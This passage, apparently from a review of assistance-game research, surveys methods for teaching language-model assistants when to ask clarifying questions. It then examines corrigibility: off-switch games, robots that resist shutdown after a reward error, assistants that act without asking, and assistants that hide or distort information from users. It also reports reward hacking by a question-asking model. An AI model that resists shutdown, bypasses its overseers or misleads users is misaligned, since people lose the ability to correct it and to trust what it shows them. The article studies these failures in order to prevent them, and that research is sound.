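The gains were larger on ADAPT, a benchmark in which a simulated household robot cooks for someone with unstated preferences, such as having drinks served first. REVOIR, which used Llama-3.1-70B without further training, satisfied 56 percent of new users' preferences when its prompt included other users' preferences as examples. A model that earlier researchers had trained on this benchmark to ask questions satisfied about 44 percent and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR.

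On ADAPT, REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, whereas Shah's pie-baking robot could start while an answer was pending. REVOIR also assumes that it will act immediately after the next answer, so it can miss a question that is useful only in combination with another. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have not yet tested REVOIR with real users.

### Learning when to ask through self-play

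REVOIR repeats its calculation at every turn. Training can instead teach a model to make the decision directly. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, come closest to the recipe of Laidlaw and colleagues. One copy of the language model Gemma 2 9B plays a user who knows which meaning of an ambiguous question she intends, and another copy plays the assistant. If she asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, she may mean the men's team or the women's. The assistant can guess, answer for both teams, or ask. Its reward is

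R = accuracy − α · (number of questions) − β · (words in the final answer).

Accuracy, scored from 0 to 100, measures word overlap with the correct answer. The assistant's prompt includes the values of α and β, which vary between conversations, so one model can learn to suit users with different preferences. At α = 20, a question is worth asking only if it raises expected accuracy by more than 20 points.

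The training method, Reinforced Self-Training, is a simple form of reinforcement learning. The researchers generated 192 conversations for each query and found the sequence of actions, such as asking and then answering, with the highest average reward across all the intended meanings. They then trained the assistant to imitate the best conversations that followed this sequence, and repeated the process three times. Averaging matters because a guess can earn a high reward by luck. For example, guessing that the user means the men's team works well when she does, but fails when she means the women's team.

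The table shows rewards for ambiguous queries, averaged over nine combinations of costs. AmbigQA contains general-knowledge questions, and PACIFIC contains questions about financial documents that only the assistant can see.

| Assistant | AmbigQA | PACIFIC |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, told the costs | −34.5 | 11.5 |
| Always answers directly | 1.3 | 42.4 |
| Always asks, then answers | −9.6 | 45.5 |
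| Trained by self-play | 6.6 | 54.3 |
| Best actions chosen in hindsight | 15.8 | 65.2 |

Some of the improvement on AmbigQA came from learning to phrase answers in the expected format, since training on direct answers alone raised the reward from 1.3 to 3.6. But the trained assistant also responded to the costs of asking questions. When α rose from 0 to 20, the share of AmbigQA conversations in which it asked questions fell from 55 to 18 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was told the costs but had no special training, asked more often as these costs rose, and Gemini 3 Flash reduced its questions only moderately.

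The experiment had most parts of the recipe, including a hidden goal, a simulated user and a reward based on what the user actually wanted. It was smaller in scale, since the assistant could ask at most one question, each query had a short list of known meanings, and a reference answer replaced the judge.

### Rewarding informative questions

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, train only the part of the system that asks questions. Their agent handles simulated customer-service requests on a benchmark called τ-Bench, using tools to look up orders or change bookings. After each tool call, a small separate model, the *clarifier*, decides whether to ask the customer something. Its reward measures how much the exchange helps a language model predict the customer's true goal:

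R = (1/L) · [ log P(g | x, question, answer) − log P(g | x) ].

Here g is a written description of the goal, L is its length in tokens, and x is the conversation so far. The reward for not asking is zero.

In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers and pay with a particular gift card. Asking her to confirm the colour and size, which she had already given, made her goal slightly harder to predict and received a reward of −0.05. Asking how she wanted to pay revealed the gift card's number and received a reward of 0.65. For each situation, training compares several candidate questions and makes the assistant more likely to ask those with above-average rewards.

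Deng and colleagues trained a clarifier with 1.7 billion parameters on retail tasks, then tested it on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Across five agents, the average success rate rose from 23.6 to 27.3 percent. The clarifier asked about 1.2 questions per task, and conversations were 0.3 steps longer on average. An untrained clarifier with 8 billion parameters asked more than twice as many questions and slightly lowered the success rate.

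The gains amount to only a few tasks. On the airline tasks, for example, an average improvement of 5.4 percentage points is fewer than three of the 50 tasks. Hidden goals also caused only a small share of the failures. One agent succeeded 15.4 percent of the time without a clarifier and 17.8 percent with one, but only 18 percent even when the customer explained everything at the start.

Information gain is a less exact target than REVOIR's value of information because it rewards learning any part of the goal, even parts that don't affect what the agent does. Deng and colleagues reduced this problem by removing personality descriptions from the goals, so most of what remained was relevant to the task. They also tried replacing information gain with a language model's rating of each question's quality. The resulting clarifier did as well on retail tasks, but its success rate on airline tasks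 was 8 percent, compared with 17.3 percent for the clarifier trained on information gain.

### The simulated user who was too helpful

In early experiments, Deng and colleagues trained the clarifier with τ-Bench's standard simulated customer, a language model instructed to reveal its request gradually. This customer would reveal the next detail in response to any general question, so the clarifier soon learned to keep asking things like "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" These questions earned high rewards in training but didn't work in more complex situations where the agent needed a specific fact.

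This is a form of reward hacking. The reward correctly measured how much the customer had revealed, but the clarifier could obtain it without working out what was missing, because the simulated customer did that for it.

The researchers fixed the problem by training with a stricter customer. If the clarifier asks a vague question, this customer replies "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked." The customer gives details only in response to a specific, relevant question, so the clarifier must first identify what information is missing.

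The reported tests used the standard, cooperative customer instead of the strict one used in training. They show that the clarifier can work with a customer that behaves differently from its training partner, but neither customer is a real person. Some people would answer an open question in full, and a clarifier trained with the strict customer might never learn to ask one.

### MindZero: learning to explain what people do

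People also reveal their goals through their actions. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to infer goals from these actions, as the assistants in the fruit and Minecraft games do. It rewards the model for proposing goals that would explain what a person did, so it needs only a record of people's actions, whereas AssistanceZero's goal head needed the true plan for every training house.

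The model writes several possible goals m₁, m₂, … and gives them probabilities q₁, q₂, … that add up to 1. Its reward is

R = Σ qᵢ · [ log P(actions | mᵢ) + log P(mᵢ) ] − Σ qᵢ · log qᵢ.

The first term in brackets is high if someone with that goal would probably have acted this way. A planning program or another language model estimates this term. The second term is the goal's prior probability. The final sum is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which rewards the model for spreading probability across more than one goal.

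For any given list of goals, this reward is highest when the probabilities follow Bayes' rule. For example, if the prior probability times the probability of the actions is 0.06 for one goal and 0.02 for another, Bayes' rule gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, for a reward of log 0.08, or −2.53. Putting all the probability on the first goal gives a lower reward of log 0.06, or −2.81. Without the entropy term, this overconfident answer would get the higher reward, at −2.81 compared with −3.09 for the probabilities from Bayes' rule.

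MindZero measures how much faster a person finishes a task when a helper uses the inferred goals. In a simulated household, the helper made a simulated person 19.1 percent faster with a trained 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, and 2.3 percent faster with the same model before training. Two much larger models without this training, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, gave speedups of 17.7 and 9.4 percent respectively. In a grid game about bringing two coloured blocks together, the trained models gave speedups of 23 to 24.5 percent, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gave none because their guesses kept changing and the helper kept turning around.

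The household speedup fell to 10.3 percent when the model could name only one goal, to 5.2 percent without the entropy term, and to 17.0 percent without the prior. The prior prevents another kind of reward hacking, in which the model lists every object in the house as part of the goal so that almost any action seems to serve that goal.

Training did not work for every model. The smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, could not write goals in the required format, so the researchers first trained it on another model's output. It then achieved a speedup of only 4.3 percent, perhaps because it had also learned the other model's poor guesses.

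Twelve people then took the simulated person's place in four household tasks. They were 19.7 percent faster with MindZero, 2.6 percent faster with the untrained Qwen3-4B, and 23.4 percent faster with Gemini 3 Flash. The difference between MindZero and Gemini was not statistically significant, though a study this small could easily miss a real difference. In all the household tests, a separate planner decided how to help, so MindZero trains the belief about the goal, while the self-play method of Berant and colleagues trains the assistant's decisions.

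### Can language models detect a hidden goal?

Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, also tested whether language models without special training can infer a person's unstated goals. They created 500 problems in five standard planning domains, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages by truck. In each problem, a person has several goals but has told a robot only some of them, and is mistaken about the starting situation. The model receives the stated goals, the true starting situation, the person's beliefs about it, and the plan the person expects the robot to follow. To succeed, it must name every goal and add none that the person doesn't have.

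The researchers tested Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3.5-27B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.3-70B, all of which have downloadable weights. They tested no paid models, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems available at the time. Many of the Mistral and Llama runs failed to finish. None of the models asked a question without being told to, but the prompt had told them to give a final answer.

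In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write questions first. Another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, had the person's true goals and answered in the person's place. The table shows how often the two models with the most complete results found exactly the right goals with and without the answers, using the same prompt wording.

| Domain | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, with questions | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, with questions |
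|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Childsnack | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Driverlog | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellite | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Questions helped both models in the block-stacking domain but made Qwen worse in the other four. One reason is that Qwen more often added goals the person didn't have. It did this in about 11 percent of its answers without questions and 36 percent with them.

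DeepSeek, which simulated the person, was also unreliable. It often listed all the goals, which should have made the problem trivial. At other times it listed only some of them, gave false information about the task, or replied that the model already had them all. A model that relied on this last kind of reply would have stopped looking for the hidden goals.

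## Whether trained assistants keep the safety properties claimed in theory

Making an assistant uncertain about its reward is meant to make it safer as well as more helpful. An agent with a fixed reward earns no more of it once someone switches the agent off, so it has a reason to prevent this. An agent that is unsure what people want can instead treat their use of the off switch as information about what they want. Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down.

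### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) derives this incentive from a single decision. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

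Suppose the action's value U is +10 or −6 with equal probability. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 on average. A rational human would allow the action if U was +10 and switch the robot off if U was −6, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 on average. The robot therefore gains 3 on average by leaving the decision to the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be positive or negative.

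Waiting helps only because the human's decision depends on U. If lightning tripped the switch half the time regardless of U, waiting would be worth 1, and the robot would do better to act at once, which is worth 2. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε, waiting is worth 5 − 8ε, which is more than 2 only if ε is below 0.375.

The gain also shrinks as the robot becomes more certain:

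| Probability that the action is worth +10 | Act at once | Wait for a rational human | Gain from waiting | Error rate above which the robot should not wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 0.9 | 8.4 | 9 | 0.6 | 6.3% |
| 0.99 | 9.84 | 9.9 | 0.06 | 0.6% |

In the last row, the robot should bypass a human who makes one mistake in a hundred decisions. This is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. But a robot that is confident and wrong will also bypass people. The researchers warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

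They also acknowledge that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in this game. If it had other sources, the robot might disable its off switch, learn more about U, and then decide for itself. *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which an assistance-game agent shuts down when it should. Two of them are that the human never requests a shutdown that would leave her worse off and that the agent knows what she has observed.

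### Errors outside the agent's uncertainty

The off-switch result assumes that the robot's belief about U is correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents games in which a programming error makes that belief wrong. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is worth 1, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. In 10 percent of cases, a sign error changes the robot's formula for the risky action to 2 + 52θ.

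The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ and still learns about it from the human. But its formula gives the risky action a value of either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so nothing the human tells it about θ can change its choice. In the 5 percent of games where θ is 1, the true result is −50, which takes 2.5 off the expected reward. Since no game can earn more than 2, the expected reward is negative whatever the human does. A shutdown command doesn't help, because the robot treats it as further evidence about θ and carries on.

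Carey then tried several repairs:

- **Hard-coding obedience to the shutdown command** works at first. The human orders the safe action, and shuts the robot down if it takes the risky one. This earns 1 in 90 percent of games and 0 in the rest. But if the robot can avoid the state in which the command works, the faulty robot does so, and the expected reward is negative again.
- **A large reward for shutting down** makes the robot shut down even when its formula is correct, so it never does anything useful.
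- **A shutdown reward equal to what the robot would otherwise have earned** works if avoiding the shutdown state costs the robot a little, and fails if avoiding it brings a small benefit.

A robot's model of what a person wants can cause problems by being incomplete as well as by being wrong. Hadfield-Menell shows that if the model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot can keep taking suboptimal actions indefinitely. The Minecraft assistant is uncertain only about the house plan, so it could fail in this way if the person also cares about something else.

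Carey argues that shutdown should depend on a module small enough to verify, rather than on the whole prior and reward function being right, and thinks such a system could probably fit within the assistance-game framework. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also separates safety from the task. It proves that no agent maximizing a single reward can meet five standard criteria for corrigibility across a class of problems that includes some where the agent can tamper with its own reward. It proposes an agent with several rewards in strict order of priority, where the task reward ranks below the safety rewards.

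### When a person's actions cannot correct the robot

A robot with the right reward function can still be impossible to correct if it misinterprets what people do. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show this in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* with a person and a robot who are building one of two four-block shapes, and only the person knows which. Two blocks are already stacked. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the next block and the robot places the last.

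The robot uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, so it assumes that she acts as she would if she were building alone. Someone who wanted the wide shape would have to place a block at the side. Someone who wanted the tall shape could place either block first, and would start at the side half the time. If the robot's initial belief in the wide shape is b, then after she places a block at the side it becomes

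b / ( b + ½(1 − b) ) = 2b / (1 + b).

With b = 0.2, the new belief is 0.4/1.2, or one third. The robot still considers the tall shape twice as likely, so it puts the last block on top. If she puts her own block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and completes it, so she gets the tall shape whatever she does.

This happens whenever b is below one third. Assuming she is more rational doesn't help, because the formula already describes a perfectly rational person working alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the robot "short-term incorrigible". The person in this game can't speak or remove a block, whereas people in the Minecraft trial could correct the assistant by breaking what it had built.

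Their remedy, Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response, has the robot reason about a person who expects to be working with a robot:

1. Calculate what a person building alone would do for each shape.
2. Calculate how a robot that expected such a person would respond, allowing for some randomness in its choices.
3. Calculate what a person who anticipated that response would do.
4. Interpret the real person's action as if she had reasoned this way.

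Suppose each correct block earns a reward of 1, each wrong block earns −1, b is 0.2, and the imagined robot in step 2 follows the Boltzmann model with a rationality of 1. If the person starts at the side, this robot places its block at the side 34 percent of the time. If she starts on top, it places its block at the side 88 percent of the time. The table shows the expected reward for each first move.

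| Shape she wants | Start at the side | Start on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A person who anticipated the robot's response would therefore place the first block at the side only if she wanted the wide shape. When the real robot sees a block at the side, it infers that she wants the wide shape, regardless of its prior belief, and completes that shape.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies for the whole game under two conditions. Each action must be the best signal for at most one goal, and signalling must not leave the pair with less reward than if the robot had known the goal from the start. The calculation is fast, with a running time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions available to each player.

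The proof also assumes that the person is perfectly rational. If the person in step 3 has a rationality of 1, the robot assigns a probability of only 0.31 to the wide shape after a side block, and it still builds the tall one. At a rationality of 5, the probability is 0.71.

The researchers tested the method by calculating the robot's belief in the same two-shape game for a range of priors and levels of rationality. The ordinary robot's belief levelled off at 2b/(1 + b), while the new robot's belief approached 1. The test involved no real people or trained network.

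This remedy could leave people who don't know the signal worse off. Suppose b = 0.2 and a person builds as if she were alone, starting at the side every time she wants the wide shape and half the times she wants the tall one. The ordinary robot always builds the tall shape and is wrong 20 percent of the time. The new robot treats every side block as a request for the wide shape, so it is wrong 40 percent of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the new robot's greater responsiveness gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate. But the person in this example can choose between the shapes only if she has learned which move leads the robot to build each one.

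### Acting alone and hiding information

Even with a correct reward and a rational human, an assistant is not guaranteed to defer if it and the human know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows which operating system version she has, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

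| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user can judge only by her own version. She refuses if she has 1.0 and agrees if she has 2.0, for an average of 1. Under the best pair of policies, which averages 1.75, the assistant waits for permission only with the newer code. It runs the older code without asking, even though the user is perfectly rational, because this is better for her on average.

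If the assistant could tell her which code it had, always asking would earn 2 and again be optimal. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information, or letting the players exchange limited messages, sometimes makes the optimal assistant defer less. They also note that the original off-switch result holds only if asking for human feedback carries no penalty. For the robot that was 99 percent sure, any penalty above 0.06 would make it act alone.

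An optimal assistant may also keep information from the person it is helping. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, call an action *observation-interfering* if it leaves the human with less information about the world than another action with otherwise identical effects. They find three reasons why an assistant that shares the human's goals exactly would take such an action.

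The first reason for an assistant to hide information is to pass on what it knows. Suppose a user asks for a list of available versions of a software package, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with her other software. It can't send her a message, so it removes the incompatible versions from the list. If she knows the assistant's policy, she learns more from the shorter list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that under some optimal pair of policies, the assistant never hides information when its whole policy is taken into account.

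The assistant's second reason for hiding information is to learn what the user wants. A user has to choose between two machines that both rely on ordinary processors. The assistant will later have to choose a machine for her and needs to know whether she prefers one with graphics processors, so it makes one of the two look like a graphics machine and observes which she picks. If she picks the machine she likes better, misleading her this way is the assistant's best response, and it hides information even when the whole policy is considered. The assistant does not need to do this if it and the user can communicate freely.

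The third reason is to prevent mistakes. Suppose a user must choose between two settings for a command. The better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability, and the worse one is worth 0. She would learn the exact values from a long manual, but only which setting is better from a short summary, which leaves the better setting with an expected value of 4. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she earns 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. Knowing the exact values makes her more careless when the better setting is worth only 1, and she loses more from this than she gains from being more careful when it is worth 7.

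In a simulation, Emmons and colleagues had an assistant hide some of five products before a simulated human chose one. Each product's value was the sum of two attributes. The human could see one attribute, and the assistant could see the other for some of the products. When the assistant had no private information, hiding anything lowered the reward. The best number of products to hide increased as the assistant had more private information. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, leaving only one to choose.

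These results qualify a claim by Laidlaw and colleagues that assistance games remove incentives for deception. The claim has some support. Training on human feedback can reward an assistant for hiding error messages, because people then rate its work more highly. In a similar example by Emmons and colleagues, the optimal assistant turns error logging back on so that the user can avoid running an experiment that will fail. An assistant that maximizes the user's true reward has no reason to seek her approval for bad work. It may still hide things for her benefit, and if it is wrong about what benefits her, through an error like the one Carey describes, it could hide the information she needs to correct that error.

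### Guarantees short of the optimum

Most of these results describe optimal assistants, which may be impossible to find in practice. For example, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a setting where, in each round, the human sees her current preference and acts, and the assistant then responds to her action. Their learning algorithms guarantee only 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best joint reward.

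A joint policy specifies a human action for every preference and a reply to every human action. With ten preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁰ × 5⁵, or about 30 billion, joint policies. The algorithms avoid checking them all by using *submodularity*, or diminishing returns. Each human action, paired with its reply, is an option the human can choose. A new option helps only with preferences that the existing options serve less well, so each addition tends to help less than the one before. Efficient algorithms for choosing such sets of options can guarantee at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible value.

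The proof that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share assumes that the problem classes RP and NP are different. If they were the same, many problems widely believed to have no fast randomized algorithm would have one. Particular games can still be easier, as the two-shape example shows.

A guarantee about reward does little to ensure that an assistant defers to the human. In the off-switch game, a robot that is 90 percent sure of its action and never waits earns 93 percent of the possible reward (8.4 out of 9). It would meet a 63 percent guarantee while ignoring the human completely. The guarantee also assumes that the assistant sees its reward after every round and that its behaviour does not influence the human's later preferences. The researchers prove that learning has fundamental limits when preferences can respond to earlier play.

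### Whether a trained network reasons this way

Rohin Shah, who helped develop the theoretical case for assistance, considers it a good framework but doubts that it would make a powerful deep-learning system safe. Deep learning searches for a program that performs well on the training inputs, and that program then acts in the world. To have the safety properties of an assistance game, the program itself would have to track its uncertainty about what people want. Training constrains only what the program does on the training inputs, and many programs could behave identically there, including some that don't reason about what people want.

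For example, a Minecraft assistant might break the rest of an overly high wall because it has inferred the intended height, or because it has learned to copy whatever the builder breaks. If the two rules lead to the same actions on every training house, they earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour the first. But the assistant could behave very differently under each rule when a person does something the simulated builder never did.

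Shah would be more enthusiastic about assistance games if advanced AI were likely to come from explicit planning or search. AssistanceZero partly fits that description because it predicts the house plan and uses its predictions to search for actions. But a trained network makes those predictions, so it is just as uncertain what they will be on unfamiliar inputs. The assistant also performed equally well without search, when the predicted plan had no direct effect on its actions.

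In the online discussion *Is CIRL a promising agenda*, another participant argued that nobody has a satisfactory model of how people's preferences relate to what an AI system observes, and that inference becomes impractical as the environment gets larger and tasks get longer. The participant still liked the approach, but as a first step rather than a solution.

Lawrence Chan was more critical in the 2026 review of the assistive bandit, concluding that formalisms of this kind had been too hard to apply directly to large models and complicated settings, and had not been very fruitful as theory either. By 2022, developers had settled on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a cruder method in which no person acts alongside the AI and people's uncertainty about their own preferences is not explicitly modeled.

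In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues had already responded to the charge of intractability. They wrote that researchers had largely dismissed assistance games for complex settings because the obstacles seemed insurmountable, and they presented the Minecraft assistant as evidence that such games can be solved. The Minecraft task has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, so the result is strong evidence against the claim that the approach works only with a handful of goals. Chan's verdict also concerned large models, and the result is weaker evidence against it because attempts to train language models this way have covered only narrow tasks.

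The Minecraft result doesn't settle Shah's objection either. The assistant helped with new houses and new people, so its behaviour generalized beyond the exact training inputs. But every house came from the same dataset, and the participants had the same kind of goal as the simulated builder. The trial did not test what the assistant would do if someone wanted it to stop.

### What the test environments measure

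The bandit, fruit and Minecraft experiments measured how much an assistant helped, using reward, completed work, human effort or people's ratings. None of these environments had an off switch. In one version of the bandit game, the robot decided whether the human could act.

Some experiments came closer to measuring deference. In the shared-control studies, people rated how much control they felt they had, and the quadrotor pilots took over completely whenever they pressed a key. But the designers programmed that rule, so it does not show that uncertainty about the reward made the copilot defer. The Minecraft assistant's response to corrections impressed participants, but Laidlaw and colleagues did not report how often it responded this way, or how often it rebuilt something a person had removed.

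An assistant that obstructs the human could score as well on the Minecraft measures as one that helps. If it stopped the human from placing blocks and then placed them itself, the human would take fewer actions and the assistant would build more of the house.

Testing the theory with a stop button would require a simulated builder who presses it for reasons connected to what she wants, such as seeing the assistant build in the wrong place. The assistant learns what human actions mean from this builder. If she never pressed the button, the assistant would not learn what a press means, and if she pressed it at random, the assistant would learn that a press is unrelated to what she wants. The most informative tests would be those in which the assistant is confident and wrong, since an uncertain assistant already has a reason to stop in the off-switch game.
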